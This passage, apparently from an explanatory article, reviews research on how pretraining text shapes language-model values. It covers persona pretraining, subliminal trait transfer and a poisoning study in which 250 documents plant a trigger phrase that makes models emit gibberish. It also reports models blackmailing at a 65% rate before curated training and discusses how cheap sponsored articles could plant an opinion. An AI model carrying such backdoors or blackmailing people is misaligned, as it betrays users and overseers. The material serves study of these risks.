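Tendencies from pretraining may also be harder to remove than those from later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour a model had learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust.

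In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching values early helps. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents, evaluating the preceding text against a written set of principles. The comments made up 2.7 billion tokens of a 500-billion-token corpus. Models of 3 billion parameters trained on the comments throughout pretraining chose risky actions in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than models given the same comments only near the end. The gap was about 4 points in a smaller version of the experiment. Training on the comments only near the end was enough to teach models to resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

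That seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues, who got most of the benefit from late additions, but the two experiments used different text and tests. Even in Tice's results, the finished model with good examples throughout training did slightly better than either version with late additions.

Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same voice as the comments. This probably means contamination is less of a risk, because the values in scattered machine-written pages don't belong to one consistent character, and developers don't deliberately train the assistant to speak as a content farm. The risk is higher if developers also use unselected chatbot answers in post-training, since those may share the tone of machine-written pages.

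Post-training may become a better safeguard as developers do more of it. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like the personas from pretraining. That would weaken the influence of web text, but it would also make the theory worse at predicting what future assistants do.

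### Borrowed names

Some models name the wrong company when someone asks who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) found this in 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, and some gave more than one wrong answer. An earlier study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), found a similar share, 26%.

A model might pick up another model's name from the web, where people have posted many conversations with ChatGPT. Neither study establishes this. *Just Ask* points to fine-tuning data from the well-known laboratories, while the earlier study points mainly to hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer. A developer could also have chosen to use another company's chatbot to write its post-training examples, which would not be contamination.

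There is even less evidence about phrasing. Words such as "delve" have become much more common in web crawls since ChatGPT's release, so a newly pretrained model will learn to predict them more often. Nobody seems to have separated this effect from the effect of post-training in a finished assistant. An assistant's favourite words and the name it gives itself are also poor indicators of its values, since an assistant that calls itself ChatGPT may not share ChatGPT's values.

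### Traits with no visible trace

Filters for bad content can't remove a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that models can pass on traits through such text, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. This training made the student more likely to say "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

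*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists several models in which researchers have found the effect, including GPT-4o, models in the GPT-4.1 class and small models from Alibaba and Google. The theoretical explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters.

Let θ₀ be the parameters of the shared starting model, and suppose that training the teacher to love owls changes them by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, including one about numbers, this changes the teacher's output by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀. A small training step with learning rate η, which moves its output towards the teacher's, changes its parameters by

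δ = η JᵀJΔ

The product of the two changes shows whether they point in a similar direction:

Δᵀδ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that increased the teacher's preference for owls, even though the prompt has nothing to do with animals. If the student starts from different parameters, its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through activations, the numbers inside a model while it processes text. It treats a preference as a direction in those numbers. In tests, the direction from one version of the model OLMo-3 helped to predict number sequences from a related version, but this did not work between models from different families.

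The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had been pretrained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median increase among these was 0.8 points. Both medians leave out the students that did not beat every control, so the typical effect across all students was smaller.

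The same pattern appears for a skill. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models were trained on text from a teacher that was good at counting letters. When the student had the same base model as the teacher, its accuracy rose from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control, which scored 9.3%.

Most web text doesn't meet the condition for strong transfer. A new model usually starts pretraining from random parameters, which it doesn't share with the chatbots whose text is in the crawl. That text also comes from many models and human authors, so any hidden signals will often point in different directions. An important exception is when a company trains an existing model further on that model's own output. If xAI updated Grok with posts the same model had written for users of X, teacher and student would share a starting point.

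The amount of text and the method of training matter too. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all of their parameters freely, and 87% of the time when the researchers restricted the changes to a very small adapter, a common way to save computing power. Full training needed far more data to transfer the preference. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained every parameter of a small model, which counts against the claim that the effect comes only from adapters.

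Ordinary prose can pass a preference between model families more easily than numbers can. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a preference answered everyday questions and a filter removed answers that revealed it. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. Later work found that the answers contained subtle traces, which people and language models could often identify. The hidden mechanism therefore matters less for most machine-written articles, because any model can learn from their openly cheerful or promotional tone.

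### Why 250 documents can be enough

A very small amount of text can teach a model a narrow response. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others, tested this by pretraining models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

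For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't reduce the documents' effect. The effect depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus.

This doesn't mean that 250 posts could make a model less honest. The trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so every document that contains it teaches the same response. Values, however, affect how a model continues millions of ordinary passages. Suppose a corpus has a million documents about trials and 1% of them contain fabrications. Adding 250 fabricated stories would raise the share to 1.02%. Raising it to 10% would take 100,000, or ten times as many if the corpus were ten times as large. Tice and colleagues used more than seven million documents about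 misbehaving AI throughout training, and the score before post-training rose by only six points.

A sponsored claim about something obscure is closer to the trigger. If nobody else writes about a new supplement, 250 articles praising it could be most of a model's training text about it. More than 250 would have to be online, since crawlers miss many pages and filters remove others, but at a cent each even several thousand are cheap. This is an extrapolation, because Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish and, in another experiment, to switch from English to German. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples.

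They also didn't test whether the response survives realistic post-training. In the language experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the response. Post-training might remove a planted opinion about a supplement less reliably than a general habit, because developers are unlikely to include the supplement in their post-training examples.

### Popular posts

No researchers are known to have trained a model on posts that people were paid to write and then measured its values. El and Zou trained models directly on messages that had won over a simulated audience, rather than mixing such messages with other web pages. The closest test is the "brain rot" experiment by Xing and colleagues, who selected Twitter posts by popularity.

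Psychopathy scores rose, and scores for other traits also changed. Llama 3 8B scored 33.5 for narcissism before the extra training, 47 after training on short, popular posts, and 21.9 after training on long, ignored ones. Its agreeableness score fell from 75.6 to 64.3 after training on the popular posts and barely changed after training on the ignored ones.

The scores don't follow the amount of junk very closely. The psychopathy score fell from 39.7 with no popular posts to 29.4 when they made up half of the text, then rose to 74.1 at 80%. When the researchers sorted posts by quality instead of popularity, the score was 46.1 with only junk but 9.3 with 80% junk, which was lower than with none. A personality questionnaire designed for people may also be a poor measure of how a chatbot treats its users. The experiment is some evidence that popular posts can change a model's answers about itself,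 but its estimate of the size of the change is unreliable.

A better test could copy the design of Tice and colleagues but replace the added documents with paid posts. It would need new questions, such as ones that check whether the model exaggerates a product's benefits or invents details to make a story more exciting. It would also need a control model trained on unpaid posts about the same subjects, and both models should go through full post-training.

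### Curated text as a counterweight

Developers can add text to the training data to counter bad influences from the web. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing most of the existing documents about AI. After post-training, the model trained with the good examples did about equally well whether or not they had also removed those documents.

Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with Claude. They trained it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. A large set of such text reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements from this kind of text lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training favours the attempts that score well.

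The models that Tice and colleagues trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on standard tests of ability. The examples also barely changed the models' scores on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which suggests that they corrected little beyond the behaviour they described. Developers who use this remedy therefore need to know what they are trying to correct. If they haven't noticed that a model favours a particular supplement, they won't write documents to correct it.
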